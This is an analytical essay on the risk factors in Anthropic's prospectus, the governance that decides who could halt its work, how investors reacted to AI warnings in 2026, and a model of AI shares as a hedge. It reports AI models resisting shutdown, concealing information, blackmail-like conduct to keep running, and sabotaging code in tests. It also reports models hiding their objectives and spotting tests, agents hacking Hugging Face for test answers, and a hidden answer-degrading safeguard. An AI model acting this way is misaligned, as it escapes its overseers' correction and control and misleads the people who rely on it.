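In the most quoted passage, Anthropic reports a concern that advanced AI systems developed or operated without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse or weaponize them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic attributes this concern to people "both within our organization" and outside it, though most headlines presented it as the company's own warning. thezvi complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot".

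Amodei has been blunter in public. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An investor who read only the famous passage would learn that some people are worried, but not that the chief executive sees at least a one-in-ten chance of that outcome.

Anthropic is more specific about how people could lose control. It warns that its models might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", resist being shut down, conceal information, or behave in a way "resembling blackmail" to stay in operation. Press accounts disagree about whether these behaviours are still hypothetical. International Business Times UK reads the passage as describing future systems, while International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*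 reports that some models have already shown self-preserving behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that models have already sabotaged code and assisted fraud in Anthropic's own controlled tests.

A less familiar danger comes from using Claude to build its successors. Claude writes a growing part of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If a model with a hidden flaw helps train and test the next one, it may pass the flaw on and may also fail to report it. The new model would then help test its own successor. Anthropic warns that such errors could be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that models could improve too fast for it to evaluate them.

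Anthropic also expects to get worse at measuring alignment. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and they may recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic calls that awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If one model misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 tests and its successor in none, the successor might be safer, or it might only be better at spotting tests. An investor who looked only at the test results could therefore see them improve while the risk grew.

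According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic detected hackers in September 2025, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Anthropic admits that its safeguards against misuse may fail, go out of date or be switched off by accident, and that it checks customers' identities more closely on some sales channels than on others. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also requires judgement.

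### How each danger becomes a business risk

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment, but not to assess the danger to anyone else. Anthropic therefore explains how each danger could affect its own reputation, costs or freedom to operate.

| Danger | Harm to the business that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|
| Models act deceptively or coercively | Public concern, regulation and lawsuits, even if nobody is actually hurt |
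| Models develop faster than safeguards | Safety incidents, intervention by regulators, damage to its reputation |
| Flawed models do internal research | Weaknesses in its own systems and in future models |
| Criminals or governments misuse Claude | Liability and lost trust if safeguards fail |
| Another company's AI causes a disaster | Backlash and sweeping regulation that hit Anthropic too |
| People come to believe that AI is sentient | New rules or public pressure that restrict how it can use Claude |

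Anthropic's shareholders could lose heavily after an accident at another AI company, even if Anthropic did everything right, because regulators and customers might treat all AI developers alike.

Anthropic also warns that it may be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", has the capacity to cover. This could be true even if Anthropic can afford the premium. Suppose an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The fair annual premium is $1 billion, which Anthropic could easily pay, but the insurers would need $1 trillion ready in the year the disaster happened. Car insurers can pay claims out of other drivers' premiums because most drivers don't crash in the same week, but a single enormous loss can't be spread that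 way. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one.

Without insurance, Anthropic would have to pay for the damage itself until its money ran out, and the victims would bear the rest. This is worse for the public than for shareholders, who can lose no more than the value of their shares.

### Why companies warn about so much

The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. A 1 percent chance of losing an entire $83 share is an expected loss of 83 cents, or $11 billion over all of Anthropic's existing shares. At Amodei's lowest figure of 10 percent, the expected loss is $110 billion, and no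 lawyer would advise omitting a risk that large from the prospectus.

Leaving something out can be very expensive. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of a material fact or omitted one that was needed. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, while directors and underwriters have to prove that they investigated properly. Damages can't exceed the offer price, so the most that buyers of Anthropic's offering could recover is about $93.5 billion. (People who bought on the exchange must show that their shares came from the offering. That may be hard here, because employees could sell other shares from the first day.)

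An unnecessary warning, by contrast, only adds a paragraph. In 1976 the Supreme Court worried that too strict a disclosure rule would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Since 2020 the SEC has required companies to include a summary of at most two pages when their risk factors exceed 15 pages. Anthropic's risk factors are six times as long as that 15-page threshold, so the rule evidently did little to keep them short.

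Warnings also protect a company's optimistic statements. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts often dismiss claims over failed forecasts that came with specific warnings. Congress created a stronger protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded IPOs, so Anthropic must rely on the courts' version. Vague warnings give little protection, which is a reason to describe blackmail and hidden objectives instead of writing that "technology may fail". Warning that something could happen also doesn't help if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors' lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, proceed partly on that ground. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to mention the 2025 hacking case, whatever its other motives.

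SEC staff may also have prompted some of the text, since their comments on a confidential draft can cover its risk factors, according to National Law Review. Anthropic amended its draft five times before publishing it.

### Why extinction fits the rules badly

*How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, September 2026) includes joke risk factors for an AI company. One begins as advice to investors to estimate the "terminal value" of the assets, then breaks off because nobody should be thinking about the word "terminal". The joke works because disclosure rules assume that investors will still be alive after a loss.

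Section 11 damages are based on the difference between the price an investor paid for a share, capped at the offer price, and the share's value when the investor sues or sells. If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue. If an AI system killed a million people and the share price did not fall, shareholders would have no loss to claim under Section 11, however badly the company had described the danger. The victims would have to sue under other laws, and what Anthropic told investors would matter only as evidence.

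It is also debatable whether extinction risk is material. As noted earlier, extinction gives an investor no reason to prefer one investment to another, so a strict reader could conclude that it is immaterial, though most people would surely want to know about it. Smaller disasters that ruin Anthropic but leave the investor alive are clearly material, because the investor would have done better with government bonds.

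The larger mismatch is that disclosure works by letting people refuse a risk. Someone who finds Anthropic's risks unacceptable can avoid the financial loss by not buying the shares, but still faces the same risk of extinction as shareholders. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this is "not an ordinary technology risk" but a matter of governance.

### Who could order a halt

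Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against other interests and may lawfully give up profit for safety. Only shareholders can enforce that duty, even though the company's conduct affects other people too. In a listed company, they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, the threshold is about 24,000 shares.

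Control of the company depends on five classes of stock. International Business Times and thezvi describe them as follows.

| Class | Holder | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and most other investors | One vote a share, together 49.9 percent on ordinary matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | A single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
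| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | No vote except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity |

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of the seven founders can therefore win any ordinary shareholder vote, although the seven together own only about 12 percent of existing shares. Their control ends only after the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days and a 450-day transition has then passed.

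The Trust has five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped design the Trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. Fortune reported in June 2026, citing a paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI, that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement.

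Part of that criticism no longer applies, because the prospectus shows that outside investors cannot outvote the founders on ordinary matters. But thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so its independence now depends on the people it is supposed to oversee. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

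Public shareholders who wanted Anthropic to stop training more powerful models could propose a resolution, but the founders could defeat it, and in American companies such resolutions are usually only advisory. They couldn't replace most of the directors either, because the Trust chooses them. Shareholders who wanted to end a pause that Anthropic had chosen would face the same obstacles. They could sell their shares, and the price might fall. Anthropic warns that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests and reduce the value of their stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that this might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

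The Trust could do more, because it could replace most of the board, and a new board could order management to stop. itbb argues in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the Trust cannot in practice halt the next training run, and that neither can management's own safety policy, customers, computing suppliers or public shareholders. That seems too strong a claim about the Trust, since a board has legal authority over what its company does. But replacing a board is slow, a training run may be over within months, and the founders and employees might reverse the decision.

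The founders are the only group that could clearly stop quickly. A lack of money would not immediately force them to continue, because Anthropic has roughly $250 billion in cash, enough to cover its promised computing payments for about two and a half years without revenue, ignoring its other costs. Competition is the bigger obstacle. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

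### Senator Warren's letter

The day after the filing became public, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei. Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) reports that she asked ten questions and requested answers by 3 November. According to Dina, she asked how Anthropic could ensure that its technology would not become an existential threat and how it would justify a valuation near $2 trillion. She also asked about its ties to Amazon and Broadcom, Dina reports. According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, another question was how much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing links to the company.

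One of Warren's two arguments was that a "massive influx of public capital" was likely to "catapult" the development of a dangerous technology, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding*. Anthropic had no shortage of cash before the listing, so the effect is probably smaller than one would expect from the sum raised. But the offering helped pay for computing that Anthropic had already promised to buy, and listed shares make later fundraising easier.

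She also argued that index funds would have to buy the stock with people's retirement savings. That is true, though the amounts per saver are small. Based on the earlier estimates of index buying, someone with $100,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would hold about $750 to $1,600 of Anthropic. The indirect exposure is larger, because the same fund owns Anthropic's suppliers. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, made this point in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*.

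No reply from Anthropic is publicly known. It didn't respond to press enquiries about the letter in October. On 18 November, the evening the shares were priced, Warren said that the company "fails to answer for" the threats to Americans' retirements and the financial system. She could have meant that Anthropic sent no reply or that she found its answers inadequate. She could not delay the offering by herself, and it went ahead the next day.

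Scherer (2026) went further than Warren in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, mainly because of Anthropic's spending commitments and what he considers the industry's murky finances. But the SEC can stop a registration only for material inaccuracies or omissions in the filing, not for the danger a company poses. Describing the possible catastrophe more fully therefore weakened the legal grounds for stopping the sale.

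### Candour, legal shield or advertisement

Some of Anthropic's disclosures are hard to explain except as candour. A company that only wanted to sound powerful would be unlikely to volunteer that its tests are becoming less reliable. The warnings also match what its leaders say elsewhere, though none of the passages quoted here is as frank as a statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. Anthropic also gave investors no figure for its spending on safety, although it had said that month that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week.

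The legal reading best explains the form, including the repeated "could adversely affect our business" and the number of pages. It doesn't explain why SpaceX, which also develops frontier models and is subject to the same law, needed only 38 pages. One possible answer is that Anthropic's leaders have talked about extinction so often that leaving it out of the prospectus would have given plaintiffs their best evidence.

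Critics suspect that the warnings are marketing. More than 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement against Anthropic before the listing. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that the company warns of uncontrolled AI while telling investors that developing AI faster is a competitive advantage, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*. The charge has some basis, because the filing describes recursive self-improvement both as a danger and as the business plan. Anthropic also promises "an age of miracles", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*, and presents itself as unusually well placed to handle the risks.

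But those claims are in the parts of a prospectus meant to sell. If thezvi is right that the risk factors understate the danger, they make poor advertising, since an advertiser would want the danger to look large. They also put off some of the intended audience. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said that "model misbehavior" made him ask whether AI companies can keep growing. The marketing charge therefore fits the founders' pitch much better than it fits the risk factors.

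The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic, read alongside the earlier drafts of the prospectus, should show whether the company raised the danger of extinction unprompted or added it after a question from the regulator. The SEC normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI's prospectus will help test whether fear of lawsuits drives these warnings. If it does, OpenAI's warnings should be about as extensive as Anthropic's, because Altman has spoken publicly of a similar risk.

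Anthropic's behaviour will be the most informative evidence. As a listed company, it must update the risk factors in its regular reports whenever they change materially. A candid company would report a serious failure of control promptly and plainly, even in a quarter when that hurt the share price, and would publish regular figures for safety spending, including unflattering ones. If the risk factors still describe harms only as things that "could" happen while incidents accumulate, the legal reading will look stronger. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model because it can no longer measure the model's safety, the charge that its warnings are marketing will be hard to defend.

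## The warnings of 2026 and how investors took them

Anthropic prepared its listing during a year of alarming news about AI. The company dropped a promise to pause, then asked the world to keep a pause possible, and two of its researchers said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Prices, interviews and investors' questions before the IPO give some evidence of how investors reacted, but there are large gaps because Anthropic was private until November and OpenAI still is.

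### A dropped pledge and a call for a brake

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will handle models that become dangerous. The first version, from 2023, "implicitly" required a pause in training if the models became too capable for the safeguards. According to itbb, version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The research institute GovAI largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

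Investors kept paying more for Anthropic's shares. They put in $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, and by May the valuation was $965 billion. SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.7. itbb concludes that nobody priced in the lower score, but this is hard to establish because Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to have hidden a discount for it. Prediction-market traders did react to the policy changes. They had once put the chance that Anthropic would ever pause at about one in three, and by June they put it at 2 percent.

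On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which recommended that the world keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, provided that other developers agreed and there was a way to check that they complied. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the old charge that Anthropic practises "doom marketing", making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous.

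Chip stocks lost more than $1 trillion that week, but this doesn't show that investors feared a pause. Semafor's *Chip stocks rose on Monday, following last week’s selloff* quotes a Morgan Stanley executive who called the fall an inevitable correction, and the shares gained over 5 percent the next Monday.

Investors reacted more clearly after 12 June, when the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A perpetual future on Anthropic's share price fell 3.7 percent that weekend, according to Exame's *Crise com governo dos EUA já mexeu no valuation pré-IPO da Anthropic* (2026). The same percentage fall in the May valuation would be a loss of $36 billion, but open bets on the contract totalled only $8.6 million. Traders were also responding to a government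 order that stopped sales, so we can infer little from the fall about how they would react to a voluntary pause in training.

### Break-ins, a resignation and an essay

On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents had hacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. Hindustan Times reports that other leading developers disclosed cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in late September.

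The effect of the July and August events on share prices cannot be isolated, because neither company was listed and their suppliers' shares were already swinging widely for other reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* that an index of American chip stocks fell 12 percent in two sessions at the start of July, before the Hugging Face attack, as investors moved money into software.

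Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that current models pose little risk and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that most headlines left out this caveat.

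Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked people in finance whether such warnings mattered to them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No", adding that the end of civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings could even help, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported a fear that alarm would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute its shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more worried about an operational failure, such as the faulty software update that wiped out much of the security firm CrowdStrike's market value.

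Of these four answers, only Sarma's dismisses the subject. The other three treat the danger as something an investor can quantify, such as more sales, more shares or a bad quarter.

### The fall of 14 September

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September. He warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Musk and Altman said they agreed. AI shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September.

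The table shows the companies with the clearest financial ties to Anthropic or OpenAI. The American figures are from that morning's trading, as reported in Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. SoftBank's figure is from Vedomosti's *Почему призыв затормозить ИИ привел к распродажам сектора* (2026).

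| Company | Shareholder in | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Nvidia | Both | −3.5% |
| Amazon | Both | −1.6% |
| Microsoft | Both | +1.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Anthropic | almost +2% |

The five companies' main businesses explain the pattern better than a fall in the value of the two developers does, because that should have pulled all five down. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argued that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI equipment, while those that buy it could stop building data centres and collect the returns on what they already had. Software shares also rallied.

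The moves are therefore weak evidence about the backers' stakes. If a backer worth $4 trillion owns $100 billion of Anthropic shares, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value should lower the backer's own share price by 0.25%, which is too little to detect on a day like this.

SoftBank is much more exposed to OpenAI, but there is no way to tell how much of its fall was due to Amodei's essay and how much to Altman's interview ruling out a 2026 listing. Both reached Tokyo between Friday's close and Monday's opening, and the interview postponed the day when SoftBank could sell OpenAI shares on an exchange.

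Other events also weighed on markets that Monday. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5 percent, and traders expected the central bank to raise interest rates that week. According to *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*, KC Rajkumar of Lynx Equities blamed bond yields and geopolitics for the fall in chip shares, and had checked suppliers and found no cancelled orders. But higher yields and oil prices were unlikely to raise Alphabet's shares while lowering Nvidia's, so the essay probably explains some of the split between the share prices of chip buyers and chip sellers.

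The fear, whatever its cause, was brief. By Thursday Intel's shares were at their highest in more than two months, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said in CNA's *Tech stocks slide on AI slowdown talks* that shares would have fallen much further if people had expected AI spending to stop. One fund manager called the sell-off a buying opportunity created by "paranoid delusion". Michael Burry, known for betting against American housing before 2008, dismissed the warnings as hype and cover for slowing growth.

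Anthropic went ahead with its IPO. Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reported on 28 September that the company had also released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. Chip shares fell again on the day of the report, with Intel down more than 5 percent. The fall coincided with news of the extinction warning in the prospectus, but NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery* attributed the drop to investors taking profits after a strong week.

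### What investors asked before the offering

The American stock market rose when Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, reports that investors might demand a higher return from AI companies for a while as they reassessed the risks. James Ooi, a strategist at Tiger Brokers, nevertheless thought such disclosure would help in the long term by showing that the managers knew the dangers.

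Investors at the November roadshow focused on two commercial questions, according to Vinn, Wang and Hu in *Investors flock to Anthropic IPO but question durability of AI lead*. They wanted to know whether Anthropic could stay ahead as Google caught up, and whether Claude could lead in office work beyond coding. They also doubted that Anthropic could keep charging premium prices if rivals offered comparable models.

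Much of the disagreement concerned revenue in 2028. The banks expected $270 billion to $280 billion, well above the $190 billion to $200 billion in some earlier forecasts. One investor who studied the offering and declined to buy expected about 30 percent less than the banks. Investors also complained about missing information. One said Anthropic hadn't answered some questions in detail, and another described a group meeting where bankers read prepared remarks and took few questions.

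The article mentions no questions about safety, though somebody may have asked one, since its reporters could not have heard every conversation. The lack of reported questions fits what Sarma had said in September, and the only reported reason for turning the offering down was slower growth.

Investors' silence on the subject doesn't prove that they thought the danger was small. Someone who takes extinction seriously can't protect a portfolio against it, so asking about it may seem pointless. An investor who plans to sell by spring also has less reason to ask about a risk spread over decades.

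### Six months or twenty years

Suppose a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. An investor who holds for t years then loses everything with probability

1 − 0.98ᵗ

| Time held | Chance of catastrophe | Average loss on an $83 share |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.006% | half a cent |
| Six months | 1.0% | $0.83 |
| One year | 2.0% | $1.66 |
| Ten years | 18.3% | $15.18 |
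| Twenty years | 33.2% | $27.59 |

The last column assumes that the price otherwise stays at $83. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent in a decade, spread evenly, is about 1.05 percent a year, roughly half the risk in the table. But he expects most of the danger to come from future systems, so an early seller would face even less risk. Coxon, who disagrees about the timing, told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios AI could be out of control by the end of 2027.

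Selling early protects only against disasters that the seller survives.

There is also a good reply to the whole calculation: an early seller needs a buyer. Suppose a share will pay $100 in twenty years if no catastrophe happens first, and there is no other reason to discount it. If everyone believes in the 2 percent risk, the share is worth 100 × 0.98²⁰ = $66.76 today and $67.44 in six months. Someone who buys now and sells then has a 1 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise gains 1 percent, so they break even on average. They were exposed to the risk for only six months, but the price they paid already reflected all twenty years of it.

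Early sellers escape the long-term risk only if they can find buyers who worry less. If other buyers see no risk, they will pay $100, and a worried owner should sell at once. A worried trader could also pay up to $99, planning to resell in six months, which is the kind of speculation that Hong and colleagues modelled.

A short-term holder like that trader can lose more on average from a warning that convinces other buyers than from the catastrophe itself. If the other buyers came to believe in the 2 percent risk, the price would fall from $100 to about $67 even though nothing had happened. Even a 10 percent chance of this within six months costs the trader $3.26 on average, more than three times the expected loss from the catastrophe.

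The same arithmetic shows how a coming sale can change an owner's view of a precaution. Suppose a pause would reduce the final payment from $100 to $95 but permanently lower the yearly risk from 2 to 1.5 percent. By the owner's estimate, the share's value rises from $66.76 to $70.22, so a long-term owner should want the pause. An owner about to sell to buyers who see no risk would get $95 instead of $100 and should oppose it. But if those buyers understood the danger and believed the pause reduced it, the seller would favour the pause too.

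### Who gains from a high price

The founders' pledges to charity are worth about $100 billion near the offer price, so a 10 percent fall in the share price cuts planned gifts by about $10 billion. A founder who believes the gifts will save lives has an unselfish reason to want a high price, and may find that motive harder to recognise as a conflict of interest than a wish to be rich. Charities that expect the money, including any that work on AI safety, also gain a financial interest in the share price.

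Employees face a different pressure because they lose their unvested shares if they resign. The wait for shares to vest also makes them long-term holders, and someone who must wait four years faces a 7.8 percent chance of catastrophe at the 2 percent annual rate. Some employees have also pledged shares to charity. Those pledges largely determine how many votes they have on special matters, so the staff with the most votes are those whose giving depends most on the share price.

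The best-known warnings are hard to explain simply as employees protecting their shares. Coxon had joined Anthropic that year and left two months before the listing, so he probably gave up valuable stock. Hubinger spoke under his own name while still employed, when the public prospectus seemed only weeks away.

Some early backers care about more than the financial return. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has funded work on AI risk for years, among those who would profit. Amazon, a large shareholder, also sells Anthropic computing power under contracts that require Anthropic to pay $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Yet itbb reports that the June order to suspend the models followed a security warning that Amazon's chief executive took to the White House, eleven days after Anthropic's confidential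 filing. His motive is unknown, but protecting the IPO price was evidently not his only concern.

The motives for the September warnings are just as hard to establish. Singh said that companies want attention during a roadshow, which supports the charge that the warnings were marketing. But State of AI argues that no bank preparing a $2 trillion listing would want a senior researcher saying that the company has no plan for superintelligence. Burry's theory of slowing growth is only partly right. Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter, but thezvi reports that its revenue still rose 45 percent over three months.

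Anthropic called for a slower industry, released another model and continued with its IPO. This was consistent with its stated refusal to slow down alone, but it would also be consistent with a company that expected no agreement and never planned to slow down. Pausing to its own disadvantage while rivals continued would be much better evidence of sincerity than publishing another essay.

### Whether a listing makes a pause harder

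The largest costs of a pause existed before the IPO, since a private Anthropic would have faced the same bills and rivals. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the year from October 2026, and it can't cancel most of its computing contracts. If it stopped all training and research for six months and kept its current mix of computing, about $24 billion of capacity would lose its intended use. Anthropic could use some of that capacity to serve customers or do safety research. But it tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

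A listing adds more immediate pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes a quarterly call on which investors complain that a cautious Anthropic has fallen behind OpenAI. A lower share price would also reduce the value of employees' pay and make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. itbb says activist shareholders could force votes, but the founders can win any ordinary vote. A Los Angeles Times columnist complains in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders get "zero voice", though their lack of influence protects a pause in this case.

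The stock market is hard to blame for the weakening of Anthropic's pledge, because the company was still private when it loosened its policy in October 2024 and when it dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. Competition and private investors' expectations may have been enough to prompt the changes, or managers may already have been thinking about an IPO. OpenAI's pause in training while it was private isn't clear evidence against the stock market either, since Anthropic also paused some of its training less than three months before it listed.

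Listing could also make a pause easier for Anthropic. The IPO and the private placement raised about $118 billion, enough for the company to survive a long delay. Regular accounts and updated risk factors also give outsiders more to check, and a case from June shows how such checks can work. Anthropic had built a hidden safeguard into its Fable 5 model that made answers worse when the model classified a user as developing a rival system. Researchers found the safeguard described in a 319-page technical document within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologised and made it visible. No stock exchange was involved, though, and the researchers could object only because Anthropic had described the safeguard in the document.

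Anthropic lost a $200 million contract after it refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, yet its valuation more than doubled between February and May. itbb takes this as evidence that investors reward visible safety, such as a public refusal, but not restraint inside a training programme. It is doubtful that the rise shows a reward for visible safety, since SAN gives annualised revenue of $47 billion, up from $10 billion the year before, and this growth alone could explain the higher valuation. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus appeared and said the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. The strong demand in November shows that any discount for governance didn't prevent the sale, but it doesn't show how large the discount was.

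A listing probably makes a short pause easier to afford, because the cash raised can cover months of lost growth. It probably also makes a long pause harder, because employees' pay and the founders' gifts depend on the share price, which falls further the longer a pause lasts. Public shareholders can't overrule the founders, so the pressure to resume would come mainly from inside the company.

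## A model of AI shares as insurance against the singularity

*Hedging the Singularity*, a paper that the finance economist Andrew Chen posted in April 2026 and later revised, describes a danger of AI that could raise the value of an AI company's shares, whereas the danger in the earlier calculations could only lower it. The "singularity" here is a sudden leap in AI that enlarges the economy but leaves most people with a much smaller part of it. Owners of AI companies would be among the winners, so someone who fears losing their income could buy AI shares as insurance. They might sensibly pay more for the shares than the average payments would justify.

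### Three futures and the value of a dollar

An extra $1,000 matters more to someone who has lost their job than it did when they had a salary. Economists call the benefit of one extra dollar its marginal utility, and it falls as people get richer. They use it to value an asset one outcome at a time:

value = sum over all outcomes of (chance × payment × weight of a dollar)

The weight is the marginal utility of a dollar in that outcome relative to an ordinary one. Barro used similar reasoning in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. Most shares do badly in wars and depressions, just when people need money, so buyers want a discount. An asset that pays well in bad times should sell at a premium.

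An example compares an AI share with a bond, ignoring the time before they pay out. In the displacement outcome, the holder has lost much of their other income to AI, so each dollar is worth twice as much to them as it would be otherwise.

| Outcome | Chance | Weight of a dollar | Share pays | Bond pays | Adds to share's value | Adds to bond's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
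| Displacement | 5% | 2 | 600 | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Extinction | 2% | none | nothing of use | nothing of use | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 153 | 103 |

The share pays 123 on average, so a buyer at 153 expects to lose about a fifth of the money. People accept a similar bargain when they insure a house, because the insurer pays when they most need the money. Even the bond is worth slightly more than the most it can pay, because it pays something in the displacement outcome.

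Extinction adds nothing to the value of either asset. This is why The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) could call buying the shares "both perverse and sensible". But extinction still affects how the two assets compare, because a higher probability of extinction leaves less probability for the other outcomes.

| Change in the chances | Share | Bond | Share ÷ bond |
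|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 103 | 1.49 |
| 10 points move from ordinary to extinction | 143 | 93 | 1.54 |
| 1 point moves from displacement to extinction | 141 | 101 | 1.40 |

In the second row both assets lose 10, which is a smaller fraction of the share's value, so the share rises relative to the bond. In the third row the share loses 12 and the bond only 2, because the share earns its premium under displacement. AI shares can therefore rise relative to bonds, as in the second row, even when investors have become much more worried about extinction.

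### The investors, the shares and the singularity

Chen's model builds on a risk described in *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012). Innovation cuts the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable, and the losers cannot share the risk with the later generations who gain.

The model has two groups. AI owners hold private AI capital that nobody else can buy. A single "household" represents all other investors, who can trade two kinds of listed shares, AI shares and the rest. A singularity has the same chance of happening every year. When it happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent but the household's fraction of it halves, so the household consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 percent as much as before.

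AI shares start as 15 percent of the economy and gain a fifth of the remainder, which brings them to 32 percent. The economy also grows by half, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while dividends on other shares rise to 1.2 times theirs. Both kinds of share therefore offer some insurance, but AI shares offer much more.

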